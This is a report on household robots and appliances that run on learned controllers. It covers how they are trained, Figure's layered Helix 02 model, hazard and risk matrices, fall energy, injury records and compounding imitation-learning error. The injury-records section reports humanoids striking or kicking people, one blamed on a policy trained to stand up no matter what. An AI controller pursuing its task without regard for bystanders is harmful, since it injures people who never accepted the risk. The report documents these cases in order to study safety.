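# Reliability and human oversight of learned controllers in household robots and appliances

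## What household robots and appliances with learned controllers are

A learned controller is a model, trained on data, whose outputs move a machine or set its heat, power or speed. Most household machines still run mainly on rules that an engineer wrote, such as turning the boiler on if the room falls below 19 °C, or backing up and turning if the bumper touches something. A learned controller replaces some of those rules with a fitted function, usually a neural network. A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to convert inputs such as camera images into outputs such as motor commands.

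Learning appeals to designers because nobody can write rules for every shape a crumpled shirt might take, but a controller trained on enough examples can handle most of them acceptably. Because its responses aren't written down anywhere, engineers have to test the machine to find out what it will do with a shirt unlike any in the examples. This uncertainty is harder to manage because the machines often run unattended. A thermostat runs all night, and a robot vacuum starts while its owners are at work. The makers of home humanoids advertise the same convenience. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), which announces the two-legged robot that the company 1X sells for housework, describes owners who hand over a list of chores and come back to a cleaner home.

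### Three kinds of machine

Almost no product has a controller that is entirely learned, so the question to ask about any particular machine is which part was trained.

Thermostats, ovens, heat pumps and water heaters regulate heat, air or power. An ordinary thermostat compares the measured temperature with a target and switches the heating on when the room is, for example, half a degree too cold and off when it is half a degree too warm. A "learning" thermostat usually keeps this control loop and adds a learned component that sets the target, using predictions of when people will be home and how long the house takes to warm up. Similarly, in some ovens a network identifies the dish from a camera image, and conventional code runs the heating programme for that dish. These appliances normally also have a cut-out, often a plain thermal switch, which disconnects the heater at a fixed temperature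 regardless of the software's commands. The learned part of an appliance therefore sets only one or two numbers, and older control and safety mechanisms limit their effect.

Robot vacuums and lawn mowers also move around. Their makers mostly use learning for recognition: a network labels what the camera picks up as a cable, a shoe, a pet or a patch of grass. Conventional code does much of the rest, including building the map, working out the machine's position, planning rows that cover the floor, stopping the wheels at the edge of a stair, and cutting power to a mower's blades when somebody lifts it. Training the network requires pictures that people have labelled. smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article of November 2026 on home robots, reports that development units of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum photographed testers' homes in 2020, and that hired workers in Venezuela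 then marked the objects in the pictures. The network outputs a label such as "cable", and a planner that an engineer wrote turns the label into a detour. A wrong label still sends the wheels the wrong way, so for judging dependability it matters little that the network does not steer directly.

Robots that handle objects depend on learning far more heavily, because a network outputs the motion itself. This network, called the policy, maps sensor readings to the next actions. Some of these robots are two-legged humanoids, and others have no legs. Isaac 1, from the startup Weave Robotics, rolls on a wheeled base and grips with two claws. *Weave’s $7,999 Isaac 1 bets home robots don’t need legs or fingers* (The Next Web, 2026) gives a deliberately short list of its jobs: collecting dirty clothes, folding clean ones and putting them away, making the bed, and tidying up shoes and toys. It does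 not load the washing machine. The choice of body changes how much the software has to get right, because a wheeled base stays upright by itself, while a humanoid such as NEO, which weighs about 30 kg, falls over if it stops balancing.

### How training produces a policy

In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task and a network is trained to copy them. An operator typically wears a virtual-reality headset and drives the robot by remote control, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and operator's commands many times a second. The training program feeds the network a recorded image, compares the network's output with the operator's motion at that moment, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. It repeats this for a huge number of recorded moments. Nobody has to define a good result, because good demonstrations are enough, but such demonstrations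 are scarce. AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where remote-controlled robots carry out tasks in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Asimov, a startup in San Francisco, sends customers a cleaner covered in sensors and charges nothing for the first three hours.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Engineers write a reward, a formula that scores behaviour at each moment. As the policy acts, the training program adds up the score and adjusts the weights to favour actions that led to higher totals. For a heating controller, the reward might be minus the cost of the energy, minus a penalty for every degree by which an occupied room misses its target. The size of that penalty determines how cold the policy will let the house get to save money. Trial and error on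 a real robot is slow and breaks things, so engineers train walking in simulation. Understanding Robots' *This startup thinks home robots need a personality* reports that most humanoids now learn their gait this way, usually by mimicking recordings of human movement. Tuesday Labs, a New York startup, had its home robot Voxel mimic motions sketched by its animators. Imitation and reinforcement learning can therefore be combined, with a person supplying the example and trial and error finding the motor commands that reproduce it without a fall.

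With either method, much depends on how well the training matches the house where the robot ends up. Engineers call a mismatch between training and use a distribution shift. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, describes one version as the "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot that practised only in simulation performs its routine very well until a kerb or a small child appears, and then it falls. Makers respond by placing random obstacles in the simulation, or by building "world models", simulators that generate interactive video of a whole scene. However, Hindustan Times notes that world models do poorly on situations outside their own training data, so makers have to go back to real homes to collect more.

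### The layers of a household humanoid

A humanoid robot has to work on several timescales. Choosing which cupboard the cups go in can take a second or more, but moving a hand toward a cup needs corrections many times a second, and staying upright needs them even more often. Designers usually split the controller into layers so that each can run at a suitable speed. At the top, a large, slow model interprets the scene and the request and picks the next step. Below it, a vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot motions. At the bottom, a small, fast controller turns those motions into motor commands and keeps the robot balanced.

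Many VLAs output their motions in action chunks, short sequences that the policy computes all at once. Suppose a chunk holds fifty motions and the robot carries out fifty a second. The VLA then needs to run only once a second, which gives a large network time to compute, and the movement tends to be smoother. But the robot spends up to a second following a plan based on an old image, and that plan can't account for a cat that jumps onto the counter in the meantime.

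The Californian company Figure has published a fair amount of detail about Helix 02, the model that drives its humanoid Figure 03. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* numbers the layers from the top down:

- System 2 interprets the scene and the spoken or written request. Its output is a series of goals such as carrying the bowls to the counter, encoded as lists of numbers, with nothing in them about footsteps or arms.
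- System 1 takes those numbers together with images from cameras in the head and palms, readings from fingertip sensors that register as little as three grams, and the positions of the joints. It outputs a target for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers, 200 times a second. Systems 2 and 1 together do the work of a VLA.
- System 0 runs 1,000 times a second, so five times for each target from System 1, and outputs the commands to the motors. It has ten million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Figure trained it by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation, to track more than 1,000 hours of human movement. More than 200,000 simulated environments ran in parallel, with their properties varied at random so that the result would carry over to real robots.

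Figure's System 0, a learned balance controller with ten million weights, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Figure argues that older robots, with separate controllers for walking and grasping and a set of rules for switching between them, were slow and brittle. The new design may be an improvement, but it makes the robot's behavior harder to check. With patience, an engineer could trace an unexpected backward step through the old code, and could write a limit into a particular line. The weights have no lines that an engineer can read or edit in this way, so assurance about the balance layer has to come from tests, or from a separate component that checks commands before they reach the motors.

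Figure's main public test is a four-minute video in which the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher across a full-sized kitchen, performing 61 actions in a row without human help and at one point closing a drawer with its hip. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* is favorable but notes that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, that the dishes were plastic, and that it was unclear how the robot would manage in a kitchen with another layout. One good run shows that the architecture can work, but not how often it works, which is what a buyer cares about.

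1X arranges the layers differently. With the 1X World Model, which the company introduced in January 2026, NEO's software first generates a short video of how the task should look, then converts the video into motions. According to smartmania.cz, five seconds of movement takes twelve seconds of computing.

### Reliability, safety and oversight

Continuous operation means running task after task, or all day, without a person restoring the starting conditions. A home robot begins each job with whatever the last one left behind, such as a dropped fork, whereas in a laboratory somebody puts the plates back between runs. Isaac 1 runs for about eight hours on a charge, long enough for 120 dishwasher runs of the length that Figure filmed. An intervention is any event in which a person must help, reset or stop the machine.

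People may call a machine dependable because it is reliable, meaning it does its job; because it is safe, meaning it does no harm; or because it is under oversight, meaning someone can notice and correct problems. A robot that freezes whenever it is unsure what to do can be safe but useless. Reliable robots can also be dangerous, such as one that clears the table on every attempt but swings its arm at the height of a toddler's head each time.

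Oversight differs from the other two because it depends on the arrangement around the machine. The same vacuum is under closer oversight at noon, with its owner in the room, than at three in the morning. Close oversight doesn't guarantee the other two. In one of the first press trials of NEO, according to smartmania.cz, a person in a headset steered the robot the whole time, yet it took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, needed two minutes to fold one garment and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Reliability can also reduce oversight, since people stop watching a machine that rarely fails.

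Four parties might notice and correct a learned controller's mistakes. Household members are closest and can turn the machine off, but they are often asleep or out, and they see only the outside of the machine. A remote operator, who watches through the robot's sensors from elsewhere, can advise it or take control, but only while connected. The manufacturer can collect data from thousands of homes and change the model in all of them. *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (Jungco, 2026) describes weekly software updates for Isaac 0, Weave's earlier laundry-folding machine. A regulator works from test results and accident reports and can force a product off the market, usually long after the first incident. These roles overlap in practice. For example, the remote operators who help NEO with unfamiliar chores are employees of its manufacturer, 1X.

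### What is on sale or in trials at the end of 2026

Shops have sold learning thermostats and camera-equipped vacuums for years. Robots that handle objects have barely begun to reach paying households, and for most of them the public record consists of prices and promised dates.

1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and promised the first deliveries in 2026. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports that customers booked 10,000 robots in five days, though smartmania.cz adds that each booking required only a refundable $200 deposit. By the end of April 2026, 1X had started full-scale production in Hayward, California, and was giving priority to its own staff, who tested the robots at home. In November, smartmania.cz still described customer deliveries as upcoming. Some American buyers should receive a NEO before the end of the year, the others later, and buyers abroad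 from 2027.

Weave is further along with a more modest machine, Isaac 0, which was already shipping in the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2026 for roughly $8,000. It takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold laundry, and remote specialists step in when it gets stuck. The Next Web reported that deliveries of the mobile Isaac 1, which costs $7,999 or $449 a month, would start in September, in California only. PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* cites the company's product page for a start "this fall", with the rest of the United States to follow through 2027. Announced dates are weak evidence in this business. Tesla, for example, has postponed customer deliveries of its humanoid Optimus until late 2027, which *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) attributes to problems with hands, durability and AI.

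Other firms are also developing or selling robots for the home. Live Science's *Have your say* reported in August that the Chinese company UniX AI has announced commercial deliveries of Panther, a wheeled humanoid that makes beds and fries eggs, and that Tau Robotics hires out cleaning robots by the hour in San Francisco. Tuesday Labs is asking $20,000 for Voxel, which is charming but does little work in what the company has shown so far. Figure has tested its robots in real homes. In September it published results for a newer model, Helix 2.5, on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes where the robots had never trained. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

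Hardware is quickly getting cheaper. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, a large Chinese maker, fell 72% from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025. Adoption for regular work has been slower. Counterpoint, a research firm cited by Hindustan Times, found that over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainers, researchers or firms gathering training data.

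## Listing the possible harms and how they differ from those of a chatbot

The seriousness of a robot's errors depends on what they cause as well as how often they happen. A robot that fails one time in twenty is a nuisance if it drops a towel, but may put a child in hospital if it falls over. Engineers therefore start with a hazard analysis, which lists and ranks the ways a machine could hurt people. For machinery, the usual reference is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, also called ISO 12100. A draft revision was open for public comment until September 2026, according to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a catalogue entry from Germany's standards body.

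### How a hazard analysis works

ISO defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. An oven at 220 °C is a hazard for as long as it stays hot, but the risk of a burn depends on who is in the kitchen.

The analyst first writes down what the machine is for, where it will run and how people are likely to misuse it, then lists the hazards. For each hazard, the analyst estimates how severe the harm could be, how often and how long people are exposed, how likely the triggering event is, and whether anyone could avoid or limit the harm. If the risk is too high, the designer changes the machine and the analyst repeats the estimate, because the change may have added new hazards.

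The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), a reprint of ISO's practical guide to the method, describes two ways to draw up the list. In a top-down analysis, the team starts from a checklist of injuries, such as burns and crushed fingers, and looks for anything in the machine that could cause each one. In a bottom-up analysis, the team starts from things that can go wrong, such as a failed sensor, and works out what harm could result. Checklists have gaps that an inexperienced team won't notice, while the bottom-up analysis is more thorough but can take prohibitively long.

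Factory methods of risk assessment also need adjusting for a home. In one of the guide's sample scales, avoiding harm counts as possible only if the moving parts travel slower than 0.25 metres per second and the exposed worker knows the danger, can notice it and can react. A toddler can't be relied on to know about a danger, notice it or react to it. ISO 12100 also leaves out damage to pets, property and the environment, and it defines a machine as having at least one moving part, which strictly excludes most thermostats. A home analysis has to cover all of these, along with privacy. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, points out in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that a robot's cameras can record the receipts and bills lying around a home.

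### Three machines worked through

The Indian reprint includes a sample matrix with four levels of severity. Catastrophic harm means death or permanent disability, serious harm is debilitating but people eventually recover, moderate harm needs more than first aid, and minor harm needs first aid at most. Probability is rated very likely (near certain), likely (can occur), unlikely or remote. Each combination of severity and probability gives a risk level. The table below applies the matrix to three machines over an assumed life of ten years. The ratings are illustrative judgements, and another team might reasonably change some of them.

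| Machine and event | Who is exposed | Could anyone avoid the harm? | Severity | Probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven starts itself at night with a plastic tray inside | Everyone asleep in the building | Only if a smoke alarm wakes them in time | Catastrophic | Unlikely | Medium |
| Oven starts itself while a child plays beside it | The child | An adult in the room might | Moderate | Likely | Medium |
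| Thermostat's occupancy model labels a motionless resident as absent, and the house cools overnight in January | A frail resident | Hardly: the resident may not feel the cold or manage the app | Serious | Likely | High |
| Thermostat leaves the heating on during a heatwave | A frail resident | A carer could, if one visits that day | Catastrophic | Unlikely | Medium |
| 30 kg humanoid falls on a toddler | The toddler | No: the fall takes about a second | Catastrophic | Likely | High |
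| Humanoid's gripper closes on a toddler's fingers | The toddler | Sometimes, if an adult is within reach | Moderate | Likely | Medium |

The thermostat has the same risk rating as the falling robot because the frail resident is exposed to the cold all night and can do little about it. A healthy adult in the same house would put on a jumper and turn up the dial, so the severity would drop to minor and the risk to low. The manufacturer ships the same model to both homes and usually doesn't know who lives in them.

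The probability column is the weakest part of the exercise. Moving the toddler's accident from "likely" to "unlikely" lowers the risk from high to medium, and the method provides no way to decide which word is right. According to the Indian reprint, the choice is subjective unless there are data, which is rare, and different teams are unlikely to agree in detail. Analysts can at least consult the accident history of an ordinary machine, but when a robot gets a new model every week, as Weave's laundry folder does, most of that history comes from earlier models. The reprint attributes the benefit of the exercise to the discipline of going through the steps. That seems right for deciding what to fix first, but it isn't enough for deciding whether the robot should be in the house at all.

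### What a fall of 265 joules means

A falling body releases energy equal to its mass times gravitational acceleration times the height its centre of mass drops. A 30 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor releases 30 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 265 joules. A 5 kg bowling ball would have to drop from 5.4 m to match it. If the robot topples like a stiff pole 1.8 m long, its head end lands at about 7 metres per second, nearly thirty times the highest speed at which avoidance is rated possible on the sample scale.

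The injury depends on how much of the energy reaches the person, which part of the body is hit, and the distance over which the blow stops. Much of the energy usually goes into the floor and the robot's own frame. The average force is the energy that reaches the person divided by the stopping distance. Suppose a tenth of the energy, 26.5 joules, goes into a child's head, and skin and plastic together give way by 1 cm. The average force is then 2,650 newtons, the weight of about 270 kg. If padding increases the stopping distance to 5 cm, the average force falls to 530 newtons. The peak force is higher than the average in both cases, and a head already against the floor can't move away from the blow. According to the Indian reprint, crushing hazards are generally fatal when they involve the head or whole body. The robot may also stay where it landed, on top of a child who weighs less than half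 as much as it does.

*Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, an essay optimistic about the field, argues that NEO's tendon drives can't produce the sudden impulse that makes a robot like Unitree's G1 dangerous. This is a good argument about blows from an arm, but it applies much less to the robot falling on someone, because gravity supplies the energy however gentle the motors are. A lighter body, a lower centre of mass, softer covering or a wheeled base would help, as would training the robot to fall more safely. Goldberg warns, though, that humanoids may also hit people nearby by thrashing about as they try to get up.

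### Comparing a household machine with a chat system

A chat system produces text, while a household machine produces motion or heat. Five differences seem to follow from this, but some are weaker than they look, partly because language models now also work as software agents that run commands and send messages.

Whether a harm can be reversed depends more on the particular error than on the kind of system. A user can delete a chatbot's wrong answer, but can't undo taking the wrong dose of a medicine on its advice. A software agent can erase files that have no backup. A robot can break someone's hip, but most robot errors are trivial to reverse. Figure's Helix 2.5 left 44% of its household trials unfinished, and a person can finish a half-made bed in a minute. Robots differ from chatbots in that the model's output can directly cause bodily injury, without a person deciding to act on it.

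People also have less time to stop a toppling robot than to reconsider a chatbot's paragraph. Some systems act even faster than a robot falls, since an agent can delete a folder in milliseconds. Others are much slower. A faulty thermostat takes hours to make a house dangerously cold, which is enough time to intervene if someone notices. It therefore needs a different remedy from a fall, where the difficulty is reacting in time.

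A chatbot's answer has no effect until someone reads it. Figure's System 1, a robot controller, sends joint targets 200 times a second, too fast for a person to check. A household can still approve a whole task, and for an oven this is a real check, because the output is only a temperature and a time. Some software agents also ask permission before they act, but people who get dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them. In this respect, robot motions differ sharply from chatbot answers, while appliance settings differ only a little.

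The most defensible of the five differences is that a household robot can harm those who, unlike its buyer, have not accepted any risk, such as a toddler, a guest, a cat or the neighbour downstairs. Older machines already do this. *Lawnmowers cause children serious injuries of the extremities requiring surgical treatment* (Koskimäki and Sinikumpu, 2026) describes ten children whom a Finnish hospital treated after mower accidents between 2009 and 2023. Their median age was four. Seven needed amputations, and none had been operating the mower. Chat systems can also harm outsiders, for example when a false accusation about a named person spreads, but that harm reaches the victim through other people, whereas a robot can injure anyone in the house directly.

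Finally, every robot running the same model is liable to make the same mistake in the same situation. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 100,000 robot-days, a fleet of 10,000 will meet it every ten days on average. Chatbots share this problem, because one chat model may serve millions of people, and so do appliances without learned controllers, because a badly designed knob is repeated in every cooker. But a fault in a household robot can be harder to fix, because a robot that is offline keeps the old version, whereas a provider can replace a chat model on its own servers. Faults in household machines can also appear in many homes at once. The first hard frost, for example, could expose the same fault in every thermostat in a region on one night, when heating engineers are already busy.

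### When stopping does harm

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user usually loses only an answer, though a refusal can hurt someone in a crisis. A household machine may be in the middle of a task that has to continue. If a thermostat shuts down after a sensor error in January, the house gets cold, which is the harm the analysis was meant to prevent. A robot that stops in a doorway blocks the way out during a fire, and a frail person may not be able to move a 30 kg robot. A robot that stops while holding a pan of boiling water leaves the pan above anyone who comes to look at it.

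The need to balance makes this worse for humanoids. Cutting the power to a standing one makes it fall, and the fall still releases the 265 joules. Engineers call the condition a machine goes to after a fault its safe state. Switching off nearly always works as the safe state for a mower or an oven, but not for a standing humanoid. CBS News reports that the cleaning-robot firm Tau Robotics gives its remote technicians a "safety mode" in which the robot lies down on the floor. This takes a moment and needs clear floor, so it works for a robot behaving strangely in the middle of a room but not for one already tipping over.

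Stopping too often can also cause harm indirectly. If a mower stops at every dandelion, its owner may look for a way to make its sensors less sensitive. ISO's practical guide lists the possibility of defeating a protective measure among the factors that raise the probability of harm. In a hazard analysis for a home, the analyst therefore needs to go through the list again and work out what happens if the machine stops halfway through each task.

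### How often each failure may happen

Someone has to decide how often each listed harm is tolerable. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) contains a grid that national authorities use to judge consumer products already on sale. It sorts injuries into four levels by how fully people recover. Level 1 needs only first aid. Level 2 may need a hospital visit and heals within six months. Level 3 normally means admission to hospital and longer or permanent effects. Level 4 is or could be fatal, or causes more than roughly 10% disability. The probability of injury covers the whole foreseeable life of the product.

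Designers can use this grid to look up the highest probability at which a given injury still counts as a low risk. The last four rows below come from this lookup. The first two are only a judgement about what a household would tolerate.

| Consequence | Example | Tolerance for one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | A dropped towel, an unmade bed | Once a week |
| Cheap damage | A broken plate, a burnt dinner | Once a year |
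| Level 1 injury | A bruise from a moving arm | Below 1 in 100 over its whole life |
| Level 2 injury | A burn that needs a hospital visit | Below 1 in 10,000 over its whole life |
| Level 3 injury | A fracture with lasting effects | Below 1 in 100,000 over its whole life |
| Level 4 injury | A fall onto a child's head, a fire in an occupied house | Below 1 in 1,000,000 over its whole life |

The tolerance drops sharply between the second row and the third. A robot may break a plate every year, but only one bruise is allowed per hundred robots over ten years. The strictest tolerance, one in a million over ten years, is one event per ten million machine-years, which no maker could demonstrate by trial runs alone.

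To estimate a machine's risk, the authorities break an accident into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose a humanoid falls once in its life in a home with a toddler. The child is within reach at that moment one time in 100, the robot then strikes the child's head or chest one time in 10, and half of those blows are life-threatening. The probability of a life-threatening injury is then 1 in 2,000. On the grid, this is a serious risk, the top category, and the maker would need to cut the probability 500-fold to reach a low risk. Across 10,000 such homes, about five children would suffer life-threatening injuries. If the robot fell once a month instead, the probability for each home would rise to about 6% over ten years.

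These inputs are invented. A real estimate would need the chance that a toddler is nearby given that the robot is falling. Toddlers run into robots and grab their legs, so falls may be most common when a child is there, and the share of the day that a toddler spends near the robot could understate this chance. A test in an empty laboratory can't measure the chance either.

### Injuries and damage on record

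The clearest official figures are for electric ranges, although software had nothing to do with the accidents. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) notice *Samsung Recalls Slide In Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* covers ranges with front knobs that people or pets could turn on by bumping into them. Samsung had received more than 300 reports of this since 2013. The ranges were involved in about 250 fires, at least 18 of which caused extensive property damage. About 40 people were injured, eight of whom needed medical attention, and pets died in seven of the fires. CPSC's *LG Recalls Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* describes the same fault, with at least 86 accidental starts, more than 28 fires and eight minor injuries.

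These numbers can't show how likely an accidental start is to cause a fire, because most people who find a burner on just turn it off and tell nobody. They do show the kind of harm that follows when a cooker heats up unattended, and a wrong command from a learned controller would have the same physical effect. Connectivity can also help. For example, Samsung advised owners of Wi-Fi models to switch on a phone alert for active burners.

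The public evidence on robot mowers is mostly about how they could injure people. Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer organisation, tested eight models with dummy limbs. The Star (2018) reported that all eight recognised a standing child, but two drove over the feet of a crawling one. Jungfer's *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"* (2024) reports that seven of eight models met the European safety standard for children's feet, but that the testers still marked all of them down for the danger to small arms or feet. American recalls have concerned hardware. CPSC (2008) reported that about 530 LawnBott mowers had blades that kept spinning when someone lifted the machine, and CPSC's *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2023) lists about 2,700 charging stations that could short-circuit in the wet and catch fire.

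There doesn't seem to be a published case series of people injured by robot mowers. For mowers of all kinds, *Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries* reports that about 10,000 American children are injured each year, 5% of them with amputations. Ride-on mowers caused eight of the ten Finnish cases. A small robot that replaces a ride-on mower might well make a garden safer, even if it sometimes fails to detect a foot, but nobody can calculate whether it does without injury counts and hours of use for the robots.

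Possible robot mower injuries are better documented in hedgehogs than in people. *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* (Berger, 2023) reports 370 cases of hedgehogs with cuts, collected from 71 care centres. At least 47% died, and at least 60% had been injured for more than 12 hours when found. Robot mowers are the main suspected cause because German noise rules forbid other powered garden tools on Sundays and at night. If those other tools caused the injuries, there should be fewer fresh injuries on Sundays, but Berger found no significant difference between days of the week. This is weak evidence because the cases came from volunteers in a Facebook group and a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

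*Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* supports the suspicion with tests of 18 robot mowers on dead hedgehogs. None of the machines detected the animal without touching it, and the damage varied considerably by model. The researchers could not tell how often such encounters happen or how a live hedgehog would respond. Newer machines that combine cameras with laser sensors avoid animals much better, according to a 2026 paper from the German parliament, the Bundestag, but Germany still has no standard test that would let buyers identify them.

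Harms from robot vacuums are even less well documented, and there seems to be no injury series comparable to the hedgehog study. Robot vacuums are light and stay close to the floor, so the likelier harms are a lamp pulled down by its cable or a person tripping. The Roomba pictures of testers' homes also point to a loss of privacy, which would not be recorded in an injury database.

The record for humanoids consists of a few press reports. In February 2026 a Unitree G1, which weighs about 32 kg, lost its balance in front of an audience and struck a man in the face, drawing blood, according to Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026). A social media post reproduced in the Greek newspaper blames a policy trained by reinforcement learning to stand up again no matter what. In May a robot tripped at a school sports day in Xinjiang, in north-west China, and began kicking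 near the performers. In June a G1 kicked a boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in the same region. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) covers both Xinjiang events and reports that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained about how slowly the staff reacted.

All three events happened at public shows. It isn't clear whether a person was steering the robot that kicked the boy; if so, the kick is weak evidence about learned control. A former Figure engineer has alleged in a lawsuit that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, but that claim concerns a possible injury, not one that happened. The academic literature doesn't fill this gap in the evidence. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical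 safety, through methods such as collision avoidance and fault-tolerant control, while the use of safety standards lags behind the technology. Barclays estimates that about 15,000 humanoids were deployed in 2025, 90% of them in industrial settings. With only about 1,500 deployed elsewhere, there would probably be few recorded injuries even if the robots were quite dangerous.

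## Finding out how a learned controller fails in a home

Household robots have too few recorded accidents to show how they usually fail, so their makers have to find the failures through testing. Sorting failures by cause helps because a robot that misses a cup handle needs a different test and repair from one that microwaves a metal tin.

Failures also differ in how easily people notice them. A loud failure, such as a dropped plate, a stall or an error message, interrupts the work. In a silent failure, the machine finishes the job or reports normal readings, and the damage turns up later. For example, a robot puts a wooden salad bowl in the dishwasher, and the household finds the crack the next morning. Silent failures are especially harmful in machines that run unattended, because nobody stops the machine from repeating them. If a robot makes the same silent mistake once a day and the household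 takes three weeks to notice, the robot has made it 21 times.

### Small errors that grow

Imitation learning trains a policy on the situations that a demonstrator encountered. A mistake can put the robot in a situation that the demonstrator never encountered, where the policy is more likely to make another mistake. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

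The reasoning is short. Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy errs with probability e at each step while it is still on the demonstrator's path. In the worst case, one mistake throws it off for good and every later step is wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T steps, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and one at the last step costs 1. The chance that the first mistake falls on any particular step is at most e, so the expected number of lost steps is at most

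e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2,

which is on the order of eT². If e is 1 in 10,000, a task of 100 steps loses about half a step on average, and a task of 1,000 steps loses about 50. Making the task ten times longer makes the loss a hundred times larger.

Corrective data can bring the loss much closer to eT. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe a procedure called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The robot runs its own policy, the demonstrator supplies the right action for every situation the robot got into, and engineers retrain the policy on the old and new examples. After several rounds, the data include the robot's typical mistakes and how to recover from them. If a single mistake loses at most u steps once the demonstrator takes over, the expected loss is about uTe. With u = 5, the expected loss on the 1,000-step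 task is half a step instead of 50.

However, the e in this formula is the error rate in the situations that the robot itself reaches, which may be higher because the policy has more to learn. And if a mistake can't be undone, such as dropping an egg, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

Loss growing with the square of T is a worst case, and later theory has narrowed down when it applies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain imitation can keep the loss proportional to T without any corrective data. Their result needs a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, a network that can represent this behaviour and acts at every step, and a training score that heavily penalises a policy for giving the demonstrator's actions a low probability. Roughly, the policy then learns from whole demonstrations. A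 candidate policy that would depart from the demonstrator somewhere in one run out of 50 will almost certainly conflict with at least one of 300 recorded runs, however long the runs are, so training rules it out. The trained policy then has only a small chance of going wrong in each run, and a run that goes wrong loses at most T steps.

Household demonstrations don't meet the first condition, since people rarely fold a shirt the same way twice. Foster and colleagues show that when demonstrators vary like this, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

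Robot arms are a further difficulty because a policy that outputs joint angles is always slightly off, whereas one that picks chess moves can match the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. This happens because the same demonstrations can fit two different physical systems, and a correction that steadies one can destabilise the other. If each step enlarges the error by 1%, an error of a tenth of a millimetre grows to about 1.4 cm after 500 steps (ten seconds at 50 steps a second), which is enough to miss a cup handle.

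The result applies to smooth policies that choose one action at a time, and using action chunks is one way to avoid it. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the machine settles by itself, as an arm does when a conventional controller holds each commanded position. Within a chunk, the policy doesn't react to its own small errors, so it can't amplify them. Although long chunks can prevent a robot from responding to a cat on the counter for up to a second, they may also keep its hand on course.

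A standing humanoid is an unstable system, meaning that it doesn't return to balance by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for unstable systems, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can guarantee that its errors won't grow exponentially. One remedy is to change the demonstrations, for example by adding small random jolts to the demonstrator's commands so that the recordings include recoveries. Reinforcement learning in simulation also avoids the problem, because the policy learns from the results of its own actions. This may be one reason makers train balance that way.

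In a kitchen, compounding error looks like drift and is usually easy to notice. The robot's hand approaches a handle slightly off line, closes beside it, and tries again from a worse position.

### Rooms that nobody resets

Errors also carry over from one job to the next. Suppose 5% of jobs leave something where no demonstration had it, such as a towel behind the laundry basket, and nobody puts it back. After 20 jobs, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that the room still looks like the rooms in the training data. As misplaced objects build up, the same policy has to start from harder situations. A robot with this problem typically does worse as the day goes on and recovers after somebody tidies up.

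A short memory makes this worse. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* notes that VLAs work best when the current image contains everything needed for the next decision. Images in a home often leave something out. An image of a closed washing machine can't show whether the robot has already added detergent, so a robot that resumes an interrupted job may add it twice. Alper Canberk, who leads robot learning research at the startup Sunday Robotics, told the Orlando television station WFTV in 2026 that many existing models still have limited effective memory. Such a memory is enough for a single grasp but not for taking a plate from the dining table to a dishwasher in another room.

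### Homes unlike the training data

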